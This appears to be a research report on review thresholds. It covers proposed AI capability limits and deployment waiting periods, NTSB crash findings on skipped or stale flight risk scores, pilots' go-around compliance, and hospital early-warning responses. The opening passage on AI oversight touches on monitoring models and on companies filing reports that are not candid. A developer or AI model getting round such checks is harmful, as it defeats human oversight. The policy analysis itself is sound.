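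He proposes that developers agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, extends this to a series of capability thresholds. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Neither post gives a number for any threshold or specifies who would judge the safeguards. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed limit. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

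One obstacle is that companies cannot readily compare their scores. Pachocki acknowledges that they train on different mixtures of data and test on different datasets. OpenAI's main test measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's own code. A rival can't run this test, and its model might predict that code badly for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total log-loss of 250. The model that splits the page into 250 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while the one that splits it into 200 scores 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

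Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes recent models capable. It reflects pretraining, the first stage of training, and Pachocki notes that teaching a model to reason step by step doesn't improve its score. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equivalent. A developer could also reach the limit and keep improving its model through later training. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would require some of the judgment that people could avoid by using a single number.

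Even so, perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger because it reflects improvements in training methods that achieve more with the same compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers it for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right metric. Choosing the limit would still be hard. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a company could build a model and only then learn that the limit was too permissive.

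### Proposals for a US federal law

The companies cannot yet rely on Congress to impose a shared limit. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026. However, Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of both chambers in January. The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

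Anthropic has asked for compulsory rules since at least June, when its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of his essay, describes a system modelled on the FAA, in which outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold and the government could block unsafe releases. Anthropic's legislative framework would also require a risk report at least every six months and an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that the framework would set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

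TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Like the limits in the companies' own frameworks, these figures specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely.

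*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a proposal based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or testers they authorize would examine the models. An authority could halt training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk, or if it reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

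That last provision would turn capability thresholds into law, but the outline doesn't set their levels. As Mynavi News describes it, an authority could stop a model, but a developer would not need permission to proceed. The law would therefore work more like the Commission's powers than like a requirement for approval. Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that they would have much force, because a company could meet the rules with a report that wasn't candid.

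### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The only new number in the November outline is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on models that advance the frontier. The 14 days start when training ends, and during them Anthropic may still use a model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use. The company may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

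A waiting period gives researchers time to examine the model. It also weakens the incentive to rush the tests, because finishing them early doesn't let the company start using the model to develop its successor any sooner. But the wait doesn't require anyone to approve the model when it ends.

The rule depends on knowing when to start counting the days, which is difficult if a company saves many versions of a model as it keeps training it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of each version's exact weights. Nobody could use that version internally, except for safety tests, until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific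 incident.

Even a long waiting period may not slow AI progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The figures depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but the explanation is plausible wherever companies release new AI models in quick succession.

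## What have crash investigations found about risk scores that should have forced a review?

Unlike the AI laws, US aviation rules require a manager to review high-risk air ambulance flights, and some charter companies have voluntarily set up similar reviews. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, has found that flights can leave without the review they should have had. Before four fatal crashes between 2019 and 2024, the crew either hadn't scored the flight or had given it a low score hours before takeoff.

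For three of the crashes, investigators worked out what a risk assessment would have shown at departure. The NTSB's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Collision with Terrain* (2020) covers Survival Flight, an air ambulance company. Its *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021) covers Island Express, a helicopter charter company near Los Angeles, and its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a crash near Halloran Springs covers Orbic Air, another Californian one.

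| | Survival Flight, Ohio, January 2019 | Island Express, California, January 2020 | Orbic Air, California, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Review threshold | "Amber critical", the third of four colours | 45 points, or certain single hazards | Above 15 points |
| Score before departure | No worksheet; green on the release log | 12 | 12 |
| Score it should have had | Amber critical | Below 45, but with two of those single hazards | At least 18 |
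| What the review required | Approval by an operations control manager | Input from the director of operations, and an alternative plan | A discussion with management about reducing the risk |

The fourth operator, Guardian Flight, left no assessment to compare with a threshold.

### Flights without a score

Early on January 29, 2019, an emergency room technician in southern Ohio was looking for a helicopter to move a patient. Two companies turned her down because of the weather, one after its pilot had studied the conditions for six minutes. She then called Survival Flight, whose control center asked the night-shift pilot to check the weather. He accepted the flight about 28 seconds later.

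The night pilot's shift was ending, so he started the helicopter for the day pilot, who boarded when she arrived and took off. About 22 minutes later, after flying into a band of snow, the helicopter crashed in a forest, killing her, the nurse and the paramedic. Neither pilot had completed the risk worksheet. The night pilot told investigators that he had expected the day pilot to fill it in when she got back.

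Survival Flight routinely skipped the worksheet. The company's manual required each base to rate its risk only once, at the start of a shift, as green, amber, amber critical or red. It didn't require a worksheet before every flight, although section 135.617 does. The night pilot had rated his shift amber, which required the control center to consult him before accepting a request. On the release log for the fatal flight, someone at the control center crossed out the A for weather and wrote a G. The NTSB stated in its probable cause finding that the company's poor safety management had "normalized" noncompliance with the risk procedures.

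The specialist in the company's control center was supposed to make sure the pilot completed the worksheet, but he released the flight without one.

A Guardian Flight aeroplane took off from Reno, Nevada, on the night of February 24, 2023, and broke up in the air about 15 minutes later, killing all five people on board. The pilot was flying on instruments in cloud, and the autopilot had disengaged and re-engaged soon after takeoff, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The patient's condition doesn't explain the missing assessment, since AIN's *PC-12 Broke Up in Flight after Pilot Became Disoriented in IMC* (2025) describes the transport as a non-emergency.

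The company required an assessment before each mission, but nobody completed one for this flight, as Flying's *NTSB Final Report Points to Breakup in Fatal Air Ambulance Crash* reports. Earlier that day, the company's on-call pilot had refused a flight because of low visibility, turbulence and icing, and another operator had also refused one. Dispatchers were supposed to tell crews about other operators' refusals, but the company's logs showed that they hadn't. The pilot who flew had joined the company five months earlier and had little recent experience in the aircraft or the area, according to Business Jet Traveler's *NTSB Report On PC-12 In-flight Breakup*.

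Another Guardian Flight aeroplane had crashed off Hawaii 71 days earlier, killing three people. Flying reports that the lack of a risk assessment was also a factor in that crash, though probably not the main one. About 13 minutes after departure, an instrument called the vertical gyro failed, which also disconnected the autopilot, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the Hawaii crash. AIN (2024) adds that investigators blamed the company's training and its failure to notice the pilot's "consistent lack of skill". A risk assessment form could have counted the dark night over the ocean, but it could not have predicted the gyro failure. The two crashes are better evidence about the company than about the form, because even after the Hawaii crash the company let another crew leave without the assessment that its own rules required.

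### Outdated scores

The Island Express pilot completed his risk form at 06:57 on January 26, 2020, and ticked one weather hazard, a cloud ceiling below 2,000 feet. That and a few items unrelated to weather gave a total score of 12. A score of 45 would have required management's agreement, and one of 60 could have led to a cancellation. He took off with eight passengers at 09:07, more than two hours after completing the form.

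By then, an airport on his way had twice reported visibility of 2.5 miles, worse than the forecasts available when he filled in the form. Visibility below 3 miles added 9 points and required the pilot to call the chief pilot or the director of operations. He was the chief pilot, so he had to call the director. He also needed a special clearance to cross the airspace around that airport in such weather, which added 8 points and required him to write down a "Plan B".

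If nothing else on the form had changed, the new total would have been

12 + 9 + 8 = 29

The form then subtracted 8 points for making the call, which would have lowered the score to 21. With or without that deduction, the score would have stayed far below 45, as the NTSB also concluded. If the pilot had updated the form, the rules for single hazards would have required the conversation, even though the total score would not.

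Island Express had no written rule about when to complete or update the form. The director of operations said he expected one before each flight and a new one after any "significant change" in the weather, the schedule or other factors. Two of the company's pilots knew of no instructions on when to complete the form, and a third filled it in once a day if he had several flights. The investigators therefore couldn't say whether the pilot had broken a company rule by leaving at 09:07 with a form from 06:57.

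The threshold of 45 was probably too high in any case. The NTSB looked at Island Express's forms from November 2019 to January 2020 and found none that reached it, which is a warning sign by the FAA's test. The company could have noticed this from its records, but it didn't carry out the periodic reviews of completed forms that its safety manual called for.

Orbic Air's form was more than twice as old. The pilot completed it at 16:13 on February 9, 2024, and left Palm Springs for Nevada with his passengers at 20:45. In between, three things happened that he could have added:

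- At about 17:30, on a flight to the company's base, he found that the radar altimeter, which measures the helicopter's height above the ground, wasn't working.
- At 19:04, the National Weather Service updated its forecast to include lower cloud and rain and snow showers across the region.
- A passenger mislaid a passport, which delayed the departure by about 50 minutes and lengthened the pilot's working day.

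The delay accounts for less than a fifth of the form's age, and without it the score would still have been more than three and a half hours old. Lack of time doesn't explain why the score wasn't updated either. The form was available online, and surveillance video showed the pilot and a second pilot in the airport lobby for about 50 minutes, using their phones.

Both companies had software that automatically e-mailed managers when a score crossed the threshold. With such an alert, the pilot doesn't have to report himself, but it responds only to what he enters. At Orbic Air, nobody filled in the new form that would have triggered the e-mail. A company could close part of this gap with software that rejects any form more than an hour old at takeoff, which would have caught both flights.

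### A score that was too low

Orbic Air's score of 12 was old, and the NTSB also questioned the accuracy of its entries for maintenance, weather, duty hours and the second pilot. Even after giving the pilot some leeway on the last two, the investigators calculated a minimum score of 18, which was three points above the threshold for review and two below the level at which the company might have cancelled the flight.

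The second pilot is an example of an entry that is hard to score. Orbic Air put him on board for a night flight over the desert as "an extra set of eyes", but he was not allowed to touch the controls while the helicopter carried charter passengers. The company's operations specifications, general manual and training manual didn't describe his role. If a form gives credit for a second pilot, it is presumably because that pilot can take over, so claiming the credit for an observer lowers the score without making the flight much safer.

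The NTSB gives only the total of 18, not the points for each line, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap existed at 16:13 and how much developed later. Correcting an initial error required someone to check the pilot's entries, while correcting for changes during the evening required him to redo the form. Apparently neither happened at Orbic Air, and the investigators listed the company's failure to ensure that pilots completed and updated the form accurately as a contributing factor in the crash.

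### Hazards that the form leaves out

Even if the worksheet had been filled out honestly and on time, it might not have stopped the Survival Flight helicopter, because the company's form left out two of the most relevant facts. Federal rules require both the weather along the route and whether another operator had refused the flight, and the form included neither.

The FAA's 2015 guidance for air ambulances, Advisory Circular 135-14B, includes a sample risk worksheet. The guidance tells operators to consider current and forecast cloud, visibility, precipitation, wind, fog, thunderstorms and icing. Operators should also find out whether another company has declined the request, and why, and include the reason in their analysis. This is meant to counter "helicopter shopping", in which a hospital calls one company after another until one agrees to fly.

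The investigators entered the details of the fatal flight into this FAA sample worksheet and got a result equivalent to amber critical on Survival Flight's scale, two levels above the green on the log. The flight was free to leave with a green score, but the FAA sample would have required a manager's approval. Under the worksheets of two other operators, the helicopter couldn't have left. Knowing about the crash may have made the investigators more careful than a pilot at the end of a night shift, but the results still varied widely between worksheets.

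A line about refusals on a risk form also depends on someone asking about them. The technician said she had told Survival Flight about the other companies, but on the recorded calls she didn't mention them and the specialist didn't ask. Guardian Flight's dispatchers didn't follow their procedure for passing on this information, so a well-designed form would have contained the wrong answer there too.

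The FAA, whose approval is the main outside check on these forms, didn't catch the omissions. The inspector responsible for Survival Flight had no helicopter rating and no earlier experience with air ambulances, and he didn't know the worksheet lacked the two items. In the three years before the crash, the FAA carried out 51 inspection activities at the company and made no unfavourable findings. After the crash, it sent inspectors who knew the field, and they found that pilots and control staff were confused about when and how to document the risk assessment.

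Survival Flight revised its forms in May 2019. The new version mentioned weather along the route but still had no question about refusals, and the pilot's own worksheet became a page of blank lines for listing concerns. The NTSB considered the changes insufficient.

### Pressure from managers

Investigators interviewed 23 current and former Survival Flight employees, and 11 of them said pilots were under pressure to take flights. Managers expected a helicopter to leave within 7 minutes of a call, and a pilot who took longer had to explain the delay to the director of operations. The company's director of safety said 7 minutes was unrealistic if the pilot needed to check the weather.

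The company had also offered a massage chair to any base that flew 30 times in a month. The fatal flight was the base's 26th in January. In a leaflet, the company told hospitals, "if other companies turn down the flight for weather–CALL US." One member of a medical crew said that when a pilot refused a flight, the chief pilot would call within about ten minutes and swear at the pilot. Three of the eight pilots interviewed said they could not declare their base red, the level that would have taken it out of service.

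Management disputed the employees' accounts. The chief pilot called the safety culture "good", and the director of operations denied that the company offered incentives to accept flights, although the massage chair seems to have been one. The employees' accounts are more convincing than the denials because they are numerous and consistent, but they are less conclusive about the morning of the crash. The NTSB infers that both pilots probably felt pressured by the 7-minute limit, but the night pilot estimated that this launch took about 15 minutes because of the shift change. Neither pilot used the extra time to complete the worksheet, and habit may explain that at least as well as hurry.

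At Island Express, investigators looked for signs that the company, the charter broker or the client had pressured the pilot to fly, and found none. Minutes of safety meetings recorded the director of operations telling pilots to land if they met bad weather, call a taxi for the passengers and take a hotel room, as he had once done himself. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had probably put pressure on himself. He was the client's preferred pilot, they were on friendly terms, and he was close to the destination when he flew into cloud. This is a reasonable inference from the circumstances, but investigators could not check it with the pilot, who died in the crash.

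The evidence of pressure to fly is weaker in the Orbic Air case. A mechanic who tried to repair the altimeter recalled that the two pilots were in a hurry to leave. The company's president, who was following the flight from the ground, said he had told the pilot not to fly if the altimeter wasn't working. In Flying's account of the Guardian Flight findings, investigators criticized weak oversight rather than pressure to fly. A missing or outdated score therefore doesn't prove that anyone pressured the crew to fly.

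### What four crashes can show

Investigators examine the paperwork of flights that crash, and nobody examines the paperwork of most flights that land. Without that comparison, it's impossible to say how much more dangerous a flight is when its crew skips the form. Two of the four crews here had no score. If crews at such companies skipped the form on 5 percent of flights, and these crashes were typical, flights without a form would have crashed 19 times as often as the rest:

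(2/5) ÷ (2/95) = 19

If crews skipped the risk worksheet on half of their flights, the crash rate would have been the same with or without it. At Survival Flight, where crews routinely skipped the worksheet, hundreds of flights may have landed safely without one.

The four crashes aren't typical either, since this section includes only crashes where investigators criticized the risk assessment. Companies that neglect the form may also neglect other things, as Guardian Flight did with its pilot's training in Hawaii, so a higher crash rate among them wouldn't prove that the missing form was to blame. The reports are good evidence of how a threshold can fail, but not of how often it does.

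A review also might not have stopped these flights. At Island Express, the director of operations had checked the weather that morning and thought the flight could go, with a delay of an hour at worst. The NTSB thinks he probably would not have cancelled it. It gives more weight to the alternative plan that the review required, which might have made it easier for the pilot to turn back or land. In that case, the benefit would have come from the preparation rather than from the reviewer's power to cancel the flight.

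At Survival Flight, four people could have given the approval that an amber critical score required: the director of operations, the chief pilot, the director of safety and training, and the manager of the control center. Employees had accused the director of operations and the chief pilot of pressing pilots to fly. The specialist on duty had looked at the weather and found it "marginal" but not alarming, partly because his weather tool left out the radar that showed the snow best. But pilots at two other companies had refused the same trip that morning, so an ordinary careful check could have stopped the flight.

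The Guardian Flight investigators wrote that even with a risk assessment, a mistaken decision would have been more likely because the crew were inexperienced and didn't know about the earlier refusals. Their main criticism was that such a crew could accept the flight "with no additional approval". A more experienced reviewer who knew about the refusals would have had better grounds for stopping it than the crew did.

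The Orbic Air crash is the clearest case for a review, because the helicopter's radar altimeter was not working. Charter flights needed a working one whatever their risk score, and the company had no exemption that let it fly passengers without one. The president spoke to the pilot by phone after the helicopter reached Palm Springs, but neither mentioned the altimeter. A score of 18 would have sent an e-mail to management and required another conversation before takeoff. If anyone had asked then whether the altimeter was working, a truthful answer would have grounded the flight. The weather was a weaker reason for a review, because the president had already discussed the forecast with both pilots and none of them was worried about it.

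## How often do people respond as required when a number is crossed, and does time pressure matter?

Crash reports can't show how often people ignore a threshold, but airlines can measure this for landings because flight recorders log every approach. Crews are required to abandon an approach that breaks the limits for a safe landing, but these records show that they do so only about 3 percent of the time. There is less evidence from hospitals, and the largest study of long, busy shifts is about hand-washing rather than a numeric threshold.

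### Landing approaches

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint the criteria for a stable approach that the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, recommended in 2000. By 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft must meet all of the following conditions:

- Its speed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it.
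- It is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute.
- On an instrument landing, it is within one dot, a mark on the cockpit display, of the correct path.
- The wheels and flaps are set for landing, the engine power is suitable, and the crew has finished the checklists.

If the aircraft fails any condition below that height, the crew must go around (climb away instead of landing). This is a hard limit, but it is relevant to review thresholds because both depend on people interrupting their work when a number is too high.

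Flight crews rarely respond as required when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis report that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in 95 to 97 percent of those cases. At 3.5 and 97 percent, about 3,500 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and about 105 of those would end in a go-around. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* cites studies by Airbus and the FAA that found similar rates of 2 to 3 percent.

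A newer count, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), gives the same result using US flight data from 2015 to 2018. Crews went around from 3 percent of unstable approaches, and from 16 percent of those the team classed as egregious.

These counts probably leave out many violations. Most airlines require a go-around if an approach breaks a single limit. But according to Blajev and Curtis, airlines' monitoring programs typically flag an approach only if it breaks more than one, and the FAA's definition requires more than two. A crew whose only error was flying too fast may not appear in the data. If crews continue mild cases even more often than severe ones, true compliance is below 3 percent.

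Compliance also varies widely around the average from one airline to another. A couple of airlines told the Foundation's researchers, off the record, that their crews comply almost 100 percent of the time. Nobody has verified those claims, but the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found large differences between carriers and called for research into the reasons. Pilots can therefore probably do better than 3 percent.

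### How many continued approaches end badly

Neither count includes how the continued approaches ended. In a survey for Blajev and Curtis, pilots who had landed from an unstable approach mostly agreed that the landing was normal, with an average rating of about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. Few reported a hard landing or reduced control on the runway, but pilots who crashed are unlikely to have answered the survey.

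Accident records give a better idea of the danger. According to IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), a report by the airlines' trade association, an unstable approach contributed to 26 percent of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. If 3.5 percent of approaches are unstable, their accident rate relative to stable ones is

(26 / 3.5) ÷ (74 / 96.5) ≈ 10

An unstable approach is therefore about ten times as likely to end in an accident. Some of that difference may come from bad weather, which can destabilize an aircraft and make the landing harder. The ratio is approximate because the two percentages come from different datasets.

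The absolute risk is still small. IATA's figures imply about 38 accidents in those five years in which a crew continued to land after an unstable approach. Suppose airlines made 200 million landings in that time, a round number for illustration. About 6.8 million would have followed an unstable approach, so about 1 in 180,000 of these landings would have ended in an accident. A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year for 30 years would have about 420 unstable ones. If the crew continued every time, the chance of an accident over that career would be about 0.2 percent, so nearly every pilot's experience suggests that continuing is safe.

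In IATA's table of accidents by type, 14 of the 70 runway and taxiway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the paved surface, involved an unstable approach. That is 20 percent, but IATA gives the share as 33 percent in the text. The 33 percent seems to be the share of all unstable-approach accidents that were excursions.

Blajev and Curtis claim that a decision to go around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 percent) by the share of those that a go-around could have avoided (83 percent). In one place, however, they describe the 83 percent as a share of runway excursions, which make up only a third of accidents, and that would lower the result to 27 percent. Many of these accidents followed a stable approach that went wrong only over the runway, so the approach limits would not have flagged them. IATA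 lists unstable approaches as a factor in 14 percent of accidents from 2011 to 2020, which is a more realistic ceiling on what obeying those limits could prevent.

### Why crews continued

The survey covered 2,340 pilots from around the world. Some had experienced both an unstable landing and a go-around in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly chose which one each of them should describe, so that the comparison would not be between cautious and bold pilots. The groups were still very unequal, with 16 percent of the sample describing a go-around and 36 percent an unstable landing. The table shows how strongly these pilots thought each factor influenced their decision, from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest).

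| Influence on the decision | Pilots who landed | Pilots who went around |
|---|---|---|
| Their own experience | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Fatigue | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| Reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Commercial pressure, such as schedules and connections | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| The aircraft's instability | 1.57 | 2.98 |
| Company pressure to land | 1.25 | 1.27 |

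By far the largest difference was in the instability itself. Pilots who landed also rated it much less risky, at 2.36 out of 6 versus 4.20 for those who went around. Yet the two groups agreed with their company's policy almost equally (4.24 and 4.29). Most of the pilots who landed thought their own approach was manageable and don't seem to have rejected the rule in general.

Pilots described these events from memory, so those who landed safely may have remembered the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. They may also have preferred to credit their experience rather than admit to pressure. But they tended to agree that they should not have made that decision (4.15 out of 6), so many were not defending what they did.

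### The proposal to relax the limits

Blajev and Curtis propose lowering the height at which a go-around becomes compulsory to 300 feet in all weather. Crews would still set the wheels and flaps by 1,000 feet and aim to be stable by 500, but a crew that missed either target could continue if it could still meet the next one. The speed limit would be stricter, at 10 knots above the reference speed instead of 20.

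The 300 feet come from a worst case in which an aircraft is sinking at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. Certification rules allow up to eight seconds for the engines to deliver enough power to climb. In that time the aircraft would descend

1,500 / 60 × 8 = 200 feet

which leaves a margin of 100 feet. The calculation is conservative, because it assumes that the descent doesn't slow at all as the engines speed up.

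The best argument for the change is that go-arounds are also risky. Crews report that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's figures imply that about 1 approach in 260 now ends in a go-around for any reason. If every crew obeyed the existing rule, about 1 in 30 would. Many of the extra go-arounds would replace landings that were very likely to be safe. The proposal is also closer to the views of pilots, since those surveyed thought they could correct their speed and rate of descent as late as about 500 feet.

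However, a lower gate would raise the compliance rate even if no pilot behaved differently. Suppose 100 approaches are unstable at 500 feet, 3 end in a go-around, and 60 of the others become stable by 300 feet. With a 300-foot gate, those 60 would no longer break the rule, so compliance would rise from 3 percent to 7.5 percent (3 of 40). To tell whether the new limit works, an airline would have to count how many aircraft are still unstable when they land. The project's review committee wanted a trial before the Foundation adopted the change, and IATA's 2022 report still quotes the old heights.

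### Hospital early warning scores

Hospitals have a closer equivalent to a flight risk score, the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which England requires acute hospitals to use for adults. According to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration*, staff measure breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. They score each measurement from 0 (normal) to 3 and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

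For example, a patient who takes 22 breaths a minute scores 2. A blood oxygen level of 95 percent, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 38.5°C add 1 point each. If the patient is alert, has normal blood pressure and doesn't need extra oxygen, the total is 5, which is high enough to require an urgent review even though none of the readings is alarming alone. If a nurse recorded the pulse as 90, the total would be 4, below the threshold.

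The table combines the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) and *Additional guidance*.

| Score | What staff must do |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | A registered nurse decides whether to monitor the patient more often or call for help |
| 3 on any single measurement | Monitor at least hourly; the medical team reviews the patient |
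| 5–6 | Monitor at least hourly; tell the medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment, expected within 60 minutes if the score is new for the patient |
| 7 or more | Monitor continuously; call an urgent or emergency team that includes staff with critical care skills |

As with air ambulances, one severe hazard is enough to trigger a review. But unlike a helicopter flight, which can wait for approval, a patient's illness continues if no doctor comes.

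Kolic, McCartney and colleagues (2014), in *Factors affecting the clinical response to National Early Warning score triggers*, followed 200 patients during their first 24 hours on an acute ward in London, using the original 2012 version of the score. Every patient who scored 5 or more received an inadequate response, compared with 31 percent of those who scored less. Only about 14 patients scored 5 or more, so the true failure rate could be as low as about 80 percent. Higher scores also require staff to do more and do it sooner, so there are more ways for their response to be inadequate.

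The overall failure rate is uncertain. Kolic and colleagues report that 47 patients, or 27 percent, received an inadequate response. But 47 of 200 patients is 23.5 percent, and the breakdowns by score, day of the week and time of day each imply about 36 percent. Missing data may explain part of the discrepancy.

Responses were inadequate 56 percent of the time at weekends, compared with 32 percent on weekdays. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of an inadequate response were about three times as high at weekends, although the data are compatible with anything from 1.3 to 7.5 times. Responses were no worse at night (34 percent inadequate) than during the day (38 percent). Thinner staffing at weekends is a plausible reason, but the study didn't measure staffing, and if that were the reason, one would also expect worse responses at night.

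Staff also have to take measurements before they can respond to a score. *Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions* examined admissions to a large hospital trust and found that 90 percent had enough data to calculate a score within 24 hours. That share rose from 86 percent in 2012 to 92 percent in 2015. Only 72.5 percent had enough data within four hours. Weekend admissions had slightly more complete records than weekday ones. If Kolic's ward was similar, its weekend problem was in how staff responded to scores rather than in whether they took the measurements.

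The sickest patients were the most likely to be missing the data needed for a score. Data were missing for 63 percent of patients who went to intensive care within a day, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Many had gone there directly from the emergency department, so they already had the attention that a high score is meant to trigger. An audit that includes only patients with a score would leave out most of those who went to intensive care within a day.

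An equivalent audit of flight risk assessments would compare the number of forms completed before takeoff with the number of departures, and a second person would rescore a random sample of the forms. The accounts of worksheets skipped at Survival Flight, and of forms elsewhere that were filled in after the trip, don't give a completion rate.

### Time pressure

*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, by Dai, Milkman and colleagues, is the largest measurement of how compliance with a safety step changes over a working day. Electronic badges recorded whether hospital staff cleaned their hands on entering and leaving patients' rooms. The data cover 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals over three years, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. AHRQ PSNet's 2015 summary of the study reports that compliance averaged about 43 percent in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and 35 percent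 in the last. Compliance fell further on more intense shifts.

Staff missed 57 percent of hand-cleaning opportunities in the first hour of a shift and 65 percent in the last. This is good evidence that long, busy shifts make people skip a step they know they should take. Sensors recorded what staff did, so the result doesn't depend on their memory or honesty. But the last hour also differs from the first in other ways, such as the time of day, and being tired is different from facing a deadline. The effect was also modest, since the failure rate in the first hour was already nearly nine-tenths of the rate in the last.

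In aviation, time pressure may do more to push crews over a limit than to make them ignore it afterwards. IATA lists schedule pressure among the causes of unstable approaches, along with controllers who keep aircraft fast or close together to land more of them. Late clearances and poor routing by controllers can also rush crews. Among the pilots in the table above, 43 percent of those who went around, as the rule required, reported one of these problems, compared with 35 percent of those who landed.

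When air traffic collapsed during the pandemic in April 2020, pressure from schedules and crowded airspace presumably eased, but IATA found that the rate of unstable approaches rose sharply that month. Pilots may have been out of practice, or controllers may have given them shortcuts that left too little distance to descend. The data don't show whether crews became more willing to go around.

None of these studies isolates how time pressure affects a review triggered by a number. Hand-washing has no numeric threshold, a go-around is not a review, and Kolic's study compares shifts without measuring how busy they were. Meta's randomized trial with risky code changes used a numeric trigger, but it varied the review process rather than the deadline.

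Researchers could test the effect of time pressure directly by giving crews in a simulator the same flight, with a score above the threshold, and putting half of them on a tight schedule. If 90 percent of the unhurried crews and 75 percent of the hurried ones called the reviewer, about 100 crews in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

### Explanations and remedies

A company that wants better compliance needs to know why people don't comply, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

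| Explanation | When compliance should be higher | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | When people have time to spare | More staff, or more slack in the schedule |
| Disbelief in the threshold | When the danger is obvious | Better evidence for the number, or a different number |
| Too many false alarms | When a larger share of alerts are real | A more selective threshold |
| Reluctance to call a senior | When calling is automatic or routine | Scripted calls or automatic alerts |

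For landings, the best-supported explanation is that pilots doubt that crossing the limit means real danger. Pilots who continued thought the instability was minor, and crews went around more often when the approach was badly unstable. Those who went around were also more likely to have had poor visibility, wind shear or a contaminated runway. On Kolic's ward, however, compliance was worst at the highest scores. A shortage of staff able to give an urgent assessment, or a reluctance to ask for one, would explain that more readily than doubt about the score.

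False alarms can make pilots doubt a threshold, and training alone won't fix that. If only 1 in 180,000 continued unstable approaches ends in an accident, a pilot who learns the true figures may reasonably still doubt it. IATA recommends an industry standard for identifying high-risk unstable approaches, which would let airlines concentrate on fewer, more dangerous cases.

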